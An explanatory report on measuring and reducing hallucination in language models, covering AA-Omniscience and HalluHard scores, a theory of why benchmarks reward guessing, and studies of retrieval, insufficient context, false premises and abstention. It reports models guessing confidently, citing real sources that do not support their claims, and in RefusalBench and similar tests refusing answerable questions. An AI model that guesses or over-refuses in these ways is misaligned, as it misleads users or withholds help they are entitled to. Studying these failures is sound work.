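The judges first decide whether the response adequately addresses the request. A response that does not do so fails, so a model cannot pass by refusing or being evasive. The judges then check whether the document supports everything in the response that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response, so the museum's four-claim answer would fail because of the claim about the arches.

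### A test without documents

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, describe *AA-Omniscience* as a test of factual recall and of whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. The model gets no documents or search tool, and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

The original version had 6,000 questions in 42 subjects, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in millions of Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers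 of answers of each kind, in that order, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how much a model guesses. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which also includes abstentions and partially correct answers.

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the benchmark in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. As with Vectara's change of articles, old and new scores cannot be compared. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, down from 60% for the model it replaced. Both figures come from the older questions, so they should not be ranked with those below.

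At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference between the two means that it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. On the other 10% it abstained or was partially correct. For simplicity, treat all of these as abstentions, so that out of 100 questions it gets 68 right, gets 22 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is then

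22 / (22 + 10) = 0.69

or about 69%. This does not mean that 69% of its answers are wrong. Of all 100 questions, it answers 22 wrongly, and of the 90 it attempts, it gets 24% wrong. The 69% means that when it fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of only 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. It gave fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1, but also far fewer wrong ones. Its lead depends on the scoring rule, which subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If the penalty were less than about half a point, Claude Fable 5.1 would be ahead. Claude Fable 5.1's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, has since taken first place in accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to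 Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, so that its rate is 50%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 10 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right, 20 wrong and declines 10. It makes no new mistakes, but its rate rises to 67% because the 10 newly correct answers are no longer in the denominator. A low rate can be just as misleading. In the first results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, but it answered more questions wrongly (about 22%) than correctly (16%).

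Jackson and colleagues point out that the net score also has a weakness. A model that declined every question would score zero, which at launch would have put it fourth out of 36 models because only three had scored above zero. In practice, every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Reports therefore need to give accuracy, hallucination rate and net score together. The test questions were also chosen to be hard, so a person who asks a model easier ones will see fewer wrong answers than these scores suggest.

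### How one model can score 1%, 10% and 70%

Imagine a model that writes summaries of ten claims each, and suppose that every claim has a 1% chance of lacking support in the article. A claim-based faithfulness test reports an error rate of 1%. Vectara's method counts whole summaries. If the errors are independent and HHEM catches every one, the share of summaries with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

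or about 10%. If the errors cluster in a few difficult summaries, the share will be lower. The same model might then take AA-Omniscience, with no documents, and guess wrongly on 70% of the questions that it can't answer correctly. The first two rates describe the same summaries in different units, and the third describes a different task with a different denominator.

The gap is nearly as wide for real models. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate somewhat above 10% on Vectara's new articles and 81% in the first results of AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test. These rates don't show that a supplied document cuts hallucination from 81% to 10%, because the tests used different material and counted errors differently. The AA-Omniscience rate leaves out the 39% of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly. Out of all the questions, it answered about 49% wrongly and abstained or gave a partially correct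 answer on the remaining 12%. Vectara's test checked the summaries only against the articles. To measure the effect of retrieval, researchers have to give the same model the same questions with and without the passages and count the errors the same way both times.

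## Why models fabricate and how much retrieval removes

Researchers have made such comparisons, and in most of them search reduces fabrication without ending it. The theory of why models fabricate helps explain this. Search can supply facts that a model lacks, but the model may also have learned to guess instead of expressing uncertainty, and search does not remove that tendency.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) covers both problems in one theory. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so the theory is mainly about factuality, not faithfulness.

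### Why true training data would not be enough

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text of a very large collection. Some hallucinations repeat falsehoods from that collection, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even if everything in the collection were true.

Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Let V be the set of valid statements, which includes "I don't know", and E the set of plausible but false ones. The judging test is half valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half false statements, drawn at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

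err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_judge is the share of test statements that it misjudges. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for every right one. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If |V|/|E| and δ are both close to zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements must write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

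The factor of two comes from looking separately at the two kinds of misjudgment. If the model accepts a false statement, it must give that statement a probability above 1/|E|. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the statement adds at least twice as much to err as to err_judge.

If the model rejects valid statements, the proof relies on calibration. Suppose that 30% of the training text consists of statements the model gives a probability below the threshold. These are all valid, and they make up 15% of the test. A calibrated model also writes low-probability statements 30% of the time. Valid statements can account for very little of this output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false, so the model's error rate is again about twice its misjudgment rate.

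Pretraining tends to keep δ small. It penalises a model more when the model gave a lower probability to the text that actually came next. If the model gave too little weight overall to statements above the threshold, it could lower its penalty by raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model with rewards.

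The theorem doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it imitates the training text very poorly. A model can therefore avoid these errors if later training moves it away from imitation.

### Facts that appear only once

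Some statements are easy to judge because they follow a pattern. A model that has learned English spelling can reject a misspelled word it has never seen. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has never seen Edwin Marlow's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. In their simplified setting, every question c has one correct answer, chosen at random, and |E_c| wrong ones. With a probability of at least 99%,

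err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose a collection has 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20% of them are singletons. The second term is then about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a well-calibrated model gives a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. With only one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%. The bound is therefore more informative for very large collections like those developers use.

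The share of facts a model has seen only once predicts its errors about facts it has never seen, through a statistical estimate devised by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples in a large sample concern people who come up only once, then about a fifth of any further examples will probably concern people who have not come up at all. A calibrated model writes about people it has not seen roughly as often as further examples would, and it can only guess their birthdays.

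The bound fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in any large collection of text. It fits invented references less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, acknowledge that these are a prominent kind of hallucination, although most publications are mentioned in several places. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, and it does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but it means that singletons do not explain one of the best-known kinds of fabrication.

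Other errors do not come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A search engine would probably not have helped either model.

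The theory also depends on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a fact is any statement in the source of the training data. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Taken literally, this would make a correct answer from the museum's archive a hallucination. The 2025 paper instead starts from whether a statement is true, but its bound covers both meanings because it assumes that the training data contains only valid statements.

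An experiment on finished chat models supports the idea that half-known facts are especially risky. For *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 short questions, many about obscure artworks and research papers. Some of these works were real, such as Abir Karmakar's *Surface 6*, and others were invented, such as *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*. The models abstained more often on invented works and fabricated more often on real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, which gives a guess a small chance of being right, while an invented work leaves none.

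### Why models guess instead of abstaining

After pretraining, developers train models further, in part to follow instructions and hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks used to compare models work against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which a wild guess might be right but a blank is sure to score zero.

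The effect appears on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong on more than three quarters. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a ranking by accuracy would place it above GPT-5-mini.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −L and an abstention scores 0, then a model that has a probability c of being right can expect

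c − L(1 − c)

from answering. This is positive only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. If the museum's chat system is 60% confident that Pell designed the bridge, its expected score for saying so is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6

and it should abstain. With no penalty, the same guess is worth 0.6. With a penalty of 1, which is the rule behind AA-Omniscience's net score, it is worth 0.2. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

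Since the best behaviour depends on the penalty, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers every question twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent.

When the instructions did not mention scoring, the remedy reduced wrong answers for all four models but also reduced accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, for example, and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. But when the same answers were scored with one point deducted for every error, the remedy raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

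Telling the models the scoring rule made them abstain more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better to decline every question. The models were overconfident as well as badly rewarded.

These results show that common benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much of today's hallucination results from it. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores. That seems likely, but measuring the effect would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

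GPT-5.5 was an extreme case of high accuracy combined with frequent guessing. When the model was released, it had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

### What a search changes

Kalai and colleagues agree that retrieval reduces hallucination, citing Lewis and colleagues' original system and several later studies, including one by Shuster and colleagues from 2021. But they point out that their argument about guessing applies to any language model, including one with a search tool. Grading by accuracy "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer".

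A search changes c but not L. Suppose the museum's system starts with a 10% chance of naming the right designer. If the search finds the archive page, the chance might rise to 95%, and answering is then worth 0.80 even with a penalty of 3. If the search finds nothing useful, the chance stays at 10%, and a model trained to maximise accuracy should still name somebody, because 0.1 is more than zero. Retrieval makes guessing less frequent, but the model still guesses when the search fails.

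Better search engines would not remove all of these occasions, because some birthdays are not listed anywhere and some questions have no answer. OpenAI concludes in its summary that accuracy will never reach 100%, however good search becomes, but that hallucination is still avoidable because a model can abstain. Avoiding hallucination therefore depends in large part on abstention, which retrieval can make less common.

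### Short questions with answers on the web

Search works best on short questions that have a single answer somewhere on the web. On SimpleQA, Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. The benchmark's own error rate is about 3%, which leaves little room for improvement. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered only 49% of the same questions correctly with its default settings, apparently without search. The two GPT-5 results come from separate experiments with different settings, but the gap is too large for those differences to be the main cause.

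Google's FACTS benchmarks show a similar pattern. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scores 55.8% on the closed-book test and 77.7% on the test with search, while Claude Opus 4.5 scores 30.6% and 73.2%. The two tests use different questions, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure the effect of search. But the scores suggest that a model with weak factual recall can come close to a stronger one when both can search.

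Newer models are very good at finding obscure information. OpenAI's launch page for its 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 91.5% accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, but gives no score for the same questions without search. It also lists a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal hallucination test, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test appears to concern misleading claims about the model's own abilities, so it provides little evidence about retrieval.

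Small models can also benefit from retrieval. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B answering alone with a system built around it. The system first answers without retrieval and estimates its confidence. If its confidence is too low, it searches specialist sources and then, if necessary, the open web. It discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks each claim. If no answer passes the check, it returns an apology instead.

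Haque and colleagues ran 650 questions from five benchmarks and had another model judge the answers. The system did best on questions about who held a position between two dates, winning 83.7% of comparisons with the model alone, and won 78.0% on questions about precise statistics. These win rates don't measure how often the answers were wrong. The system also differs from the plain model in its filtering, checking and refusals as well as its searching, so the results support the whole design but don't show how much retrieval contributed. The system also kept giving confident answers to questions based on a false premise.

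### HalluHard, a test with longer answers

People often ask for more than a date or a name. Fan and colleagues published HalluHard in February 2026 to test long answers on specialised subjects. They built it partly because models with search were already scoring close to the maximum on benchmarks like SimpleQA. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question asks whether a court should admit a witness's testimony that the defendant had planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000.

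Every conversation has three turns. The tested model answers an opening question and then two follow-up questions from another language model, which plays the user and reads the conversation before asking each one. Outside coding, the instructions require the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

The judge is itself a retrieval system. It extracts individual claims with their citations, searches the web for the cited sources, and opens the full text, including PDFs. It then checks whether the cited source exists and matches the details given, and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated.

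In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it specifies that the answers should not change over time. A judge that checked only whether the cited paper exists would have passed this claim.

This measure differs from both factuality and faithfulness. A true claim counts as a hallucination if its citation is invented or its source only partly supports it. The judge also checks the source the model names, whether or not a search returned it. A model without search is therefore especially likely to score badly, because it has to recall the title of a medical guideline as well as its advice. When search lowers the rate, some of the improvement may come from better citations for claims that were already true.

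To check the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of decisions about references and 92.5% of decisions about content. The judge's decisions matched their consensus 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content. SAFE, which relies on search snippets, reached 94.0% and 81.8% on the same claims. The new judge still differed from the students on the content of about one claim in eight, and Fan and colleagues did not check its decisions on law, medicine or code.

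To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in law, research and medicine, and checked up to five claims from each response, for at most 1,500 claims per subject. For coding, they used all 200 questions and judged each response as a whole, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same answer. A response failed if it contained a nonexistent package, import or function. The averages below therefore mix rates per claim with rates per response.

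| Hallucination rate (%) | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's by somewhat less than a third. This comparison is much closer to a fair test of search than the FACTS scores, because each model had the same opening questions and the same judge with and without search. The follow-up questions could differ, since they depended on the model's earlier answers.

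The benefit was largest for research and medicine, where the models had the most errors to remove. With search, the rate rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding and for GPT-5.2-thinking on law. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. For coding, a difference of 3.3 points would be only about 1.3 standard errors even if all 600 responses in each condition were independent, and responses from the same conversation are not.

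The 2.1-point legal increase is also smaller than the differences Fan and colleagues found when they varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering. Without search, its legal rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The results therefore don't show that search made either model worse, only that it brought no clear benefit in those two cases. The subject alone doesn't explain this, because with search GPT-5.2-thinking's coding rate fell by half and Claude Opus 4.5's legal rate fell by almost 12 points.

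### Real references with unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues also reported results on the judge's two checks separately for the research questions, and search improved them much more on one check than on the other.

| Failure rate on research questions (%) | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1 | 73.8 |
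| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |

With search, both models almost always cited sources that existed. But the sources GPT-5.2-thinking cited still failed to support more than half of its claims. A reader who clicked on a few links and found real papers would trust the claims too much.

Fan and colleagues suggest that this follows from what is easy to find online. A paper's title appears on many web pages, while its detailed findings may appear only in the full text. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages and GPT cited more research papers, which probably explains some of the difference in their content failures. An encyclopedia page is easier to read and summarise correctly, so Claude's lower rate is not clear evidence that it reads sources more carefully. GPT's sources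 might be more useful to a specialist who needs the original research, provided the specialist checks them.

Errors can also carry over from earlier turns. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own mistakes. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, or about 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256. In coding, the hallucination rate fell in later turns, apparently because follow-up questions tended to be narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

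Changing the temperature hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5's average fabrication rate without search, which was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause of fabrication in these answers. The false claims are often among the model's most probable outputs, so a developer can't remove them by lowering the temperature.

More capable models hallucinated less. The average rate without search was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, all with little or no reasoning. These models all date from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger ones, so current rates are probably lower. How much search still helps is harder to predict, because a model that knows more has fewer gaps for search to fill, but one that searches better and can open PDFs may fill more of them.

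## When the retrieved passages do not hold the answer

A search for the designer of the museum's bridge might return a page that describes the bridge's stone, arches and opening day but never names the designer. The model then has to recall the name, guess it or abstain. A relevance score won't reveal that the name is missing, because the page is about the bridge.

### Relevant but insufficient passages

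*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the property that such a page lacks. Retrieved context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The context must contain everything needed for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is on topic for the question "What country does Ali live in?", but it is insufficient because Paris could be in France or Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

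A retrieved page is sufficient if it gives a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. When the question is who designed something, a page that names Thomas Pell as the designer is sufficient because a person's name is a plausible answer, even though Pell never existed. Software can therefore check for sufficiency without the correct answer, which wouldn't be available in real use.

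To label large numbers of cases, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as an automatic rater. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that lead to an answer, work through them and then give a verdict. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, the rater was right 93% of the time. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the context was right 81% of the time, and that method works only when the answer is already known.

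They applied the rater to three datasets:

- **FreshQA** has 452 questions about facts that can change, with web pages chosen by hand to support the answers. The rater found 77% of the contexts sufficient.
- **Musique** questions require a model to combine two to four facts. In a sample of 500, 45% of the contexts were sufficient.
- **HotpotQA** has questions about Wikipedia articles, some of which also combine facts. With five retrieved passages per question, about 44% of the contexts were sufficient.

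### Whether fewer abstentions mean more errors

Retrieval made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. These are 2024 models, so the percentages are poor evidence of how often current ones abstain. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident, so that it hallucinates when it should abstain.

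The drop in abstention does not establish this. The questions all had answers, so a working retrieval system should decline fewer of them, and the change is harmful only where the added answers are wrong. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without documents has good reason to think its knowledge is out of date. With documents, Gemini was right in 89.1% of the FreshQA cases with sufficient context and 41.2% of the others, so its overall accuracy was

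0.774 × 89.1% + 0.226 × 41.2% ≈ 78%

It therefore correctly answered most of the questions on which it no longer abstained. Mistral 7B, a small model, showed a similar pattern on Musique. Retrieval reduced its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, but its wrong answers also fell, from 63.6% to 59.4%, while its correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%.

The risk of a wrong answer is greater when the context is insufficient. In the hand-labelled cases with insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained in half, answered wrongly in 40.4% and answered correctly in 9.6%, so about four in five of its answers were wrong. GPT-4o answered fewer of these cases, getting 23.1% right and 15.4% wrong.

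On the three larger datasets, however, the stronger models were right in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think that the models had learned many of these answers in training. But some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer closed-book. A guess at a yes-or-no question, or at which of two bands has more members, has an even chance of being right. A passage can also supply the one fact that the model lacks. For a question about which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series, the context listed the film's actresses, and the model could supply the role from what it had learned in training. In other cases the automatic rater had made a mistake. Models got only 8–23% of the insufficient cases right on the hand-labelled questions, probably because those questions depended more on their context.

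A stricter test needs questions that neither the documents nor the model's training can answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) includes 300 such questions about additions to the video game Minecraft. The search index contained only wiki pages from before April 2025, and the questions came from pages created later. Another 700 questions could be answered from the older pages. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, a single search raised the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable questions from 17.1% to 56.4%, and accuracy on the answerable ones from 24.3% to 68.5%.

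One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. Without documents, Llama 3.3 70B answered 8, but the correct number was 4. The older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context listed only these versions and did not contain the answer. Passages that cover a subject thoroughly can thus help a model identify what is missing.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Their unanswerable questions include ones about future events, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and ones too vague to have a single answer. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but reduced correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%.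 The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%.

The content of the retrieved documents helps explain the drop. People write about what is known far more often than about what nobody knows, and only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. The models abstained at least about 90% of the time when all the documents indicated this, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. Whether retrieval makes models too ready to answer therefore depends on how readily they guess without documents and on whether the passages indicate that there is no answer.

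### Questions whose answers are missing from the documents

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) describe an August 2026 test of how commercial products respond when their documents lack the answer. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions and uploaded the same collection to retrieval products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. They found that the collection lacked the answers to 18 questions, and kept these as a test because a system that answers only from its documents should decline them. They asked each product every question three times, which gave 54 trials per product where the answer was absent.

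| System | Accuracy on all questions | Questions declined | Absent-answer trials answered | Wrong answers in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 3 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 20 |

Gemini ranks first on accuracy, although it answered nearly every question that its documents could not answer. The accuracy score doesn't show this problem, partly because these questions make up less than 2% of the test. Like other accuracy scores, it also rewards guessing, and it gives full credit for a correct answer recalled from training. Gemini's answer was correct in 33 of the 53 trials.

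Do Rosario and colleagues subtracted four points for every wrong answer. They applied the same penalty to any answer, even a correct one, when the source material did not contain the answer. With these penalties, OpenAI had the highest average score, 0.862, followed by Gemini with 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai with 0.767.

Whether a correct but unsupported answer deserves a penalty depends on the use. A museum visitor might welcome one, but a law firm that wants answers only from its own files would not. A model is also unlikely to have learned the contents of private files in training, so Do Rosario and colleagues expect that answering without support from the files would produce confident fabrications, though they did not test this.

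The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to separate the two more cautious products. But the gap between those two and Gemini is very large, and the prompts did not favour CustomGPT.ai, since only the OpenAI and Gemini systems were told to decline when the documents lacked an answer. The Gemini product ran a preview of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash with minimal reasoning, so its result may not hold for Google's stronger models.

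CustomGPT.ai's caution also led it to decline questions whose answers were in the collection. This happened 289 times across the three runs, or about 10% of the time. In 89% of these cases its search had returned no citations, so better search might have found many of the answers.

### False premises

Suppose a visitor asks, "When did Thomas Pell finish the bridge?" The archive page gives 1879 as the opening year, and a model that answers "1879" has accepted the question's assumption that Pell built the bridge. Haque and colleagues saw the same mistake in their tiered search system. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the system found a report of his 2022 victory and confirmed a second title. They attributed about 14 of the system's failures to this mistake.

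Search can make models more likely to answer questions they should decline. On questions with false premises, like "How many eggs do tigers lay?", Xie and colleagues found that the average rate of correct abstention fell from 69.6% without search to 60.7% with it. Hermes3-3B accounts for much of the fall, and the average for the other models fell from about 68% to 64%.

A model can also make the opposite error and reject a true premise. When Thakur and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B about copper horse armour, it replied that this was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. The item was real but newer than the documents. They call this premise denial, and they don't count it as correct abstention because the model had no evidence that the item didn't exist. On the unanswerable questions, premise denials made up 32.4% of responses without retrieval and 13.8% after one search.

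Methods that check premises explicitly tend to reject true premises as well as false ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) had models judge individual premises as true or false. On simple facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of false premises but accepted only 76% of true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of false premises but accepted only 31% of true ones.

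This matters because most questions have true premises. Wang and colleagues found a false premise in about 13% of 100 questions sampled from real chats. If each question has one premise, a system that used the better of these two checks would rightly challenge about 12 of 100 questions and wrongly challenge about 21. When they scored several methods with true and false premises in these proportions, simply answering the question did best overall. False premises may be more common in medicine or law, where users know less about the subject, so checking might be worth more there.

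### The cost of answering less often

The simplest remedy is for the model to abstain whenever the context is insufficient. On Musique, that would leave 55% of questions unanswered. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right in 83.4% of cases with sufficient context and 49.5% of the rest, so abstaining would cut its correct answers from about 65% of all questions to 37%. Abstaining works much better on the hand-labelled set, where Gemini would lose about 10 correct answers and avoid 40 wrong ones for every 100 insufficient cases.

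Joren and colleagues propose a more flexible method, often called selective answering. It combines the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, uses the two signals to predict whether the answer is a hallucination:

score = b + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficiency

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the method learns b and the two weights from examples. A higher score means a safer answer, and the system abstains if the score falls below a threshold chosen by the developer. The threshold sets the coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Insufficient context lowers the score but doesn't rule out an answer, so a model that is confident for good reason can still respond.

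When both methods answered the same share of questions, adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2–10% compared with confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was more than 5% when the model answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma 27B on Musique, the label made no difference. The method also takes more computation, since a second model has to judge every context. For open models, Joren and colleagues estimated confidence by sampling 20 answers per question and having the model evaluate them repeatedly.

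A developer can also tell the model to abstain. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and point out any gaps reduced these rates to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. Llama then withheld answers to 7% of the covered parts, up from 1%, while Claude withheld none. The test had only 30 cases, all written by one author, but the effect is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

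Xie and colleagues tested more varied questions and found smaller gains from instructions. Telling models that abstention was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%.

Some models refuse too often when a prompt gives them the option. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) introduced defects such as missing facts and false premises into questions and passages, and gave models a list of refusal codes. With a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those that were slightly unclear and still answerable. The best model refused for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, the best result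 was 47.4%.

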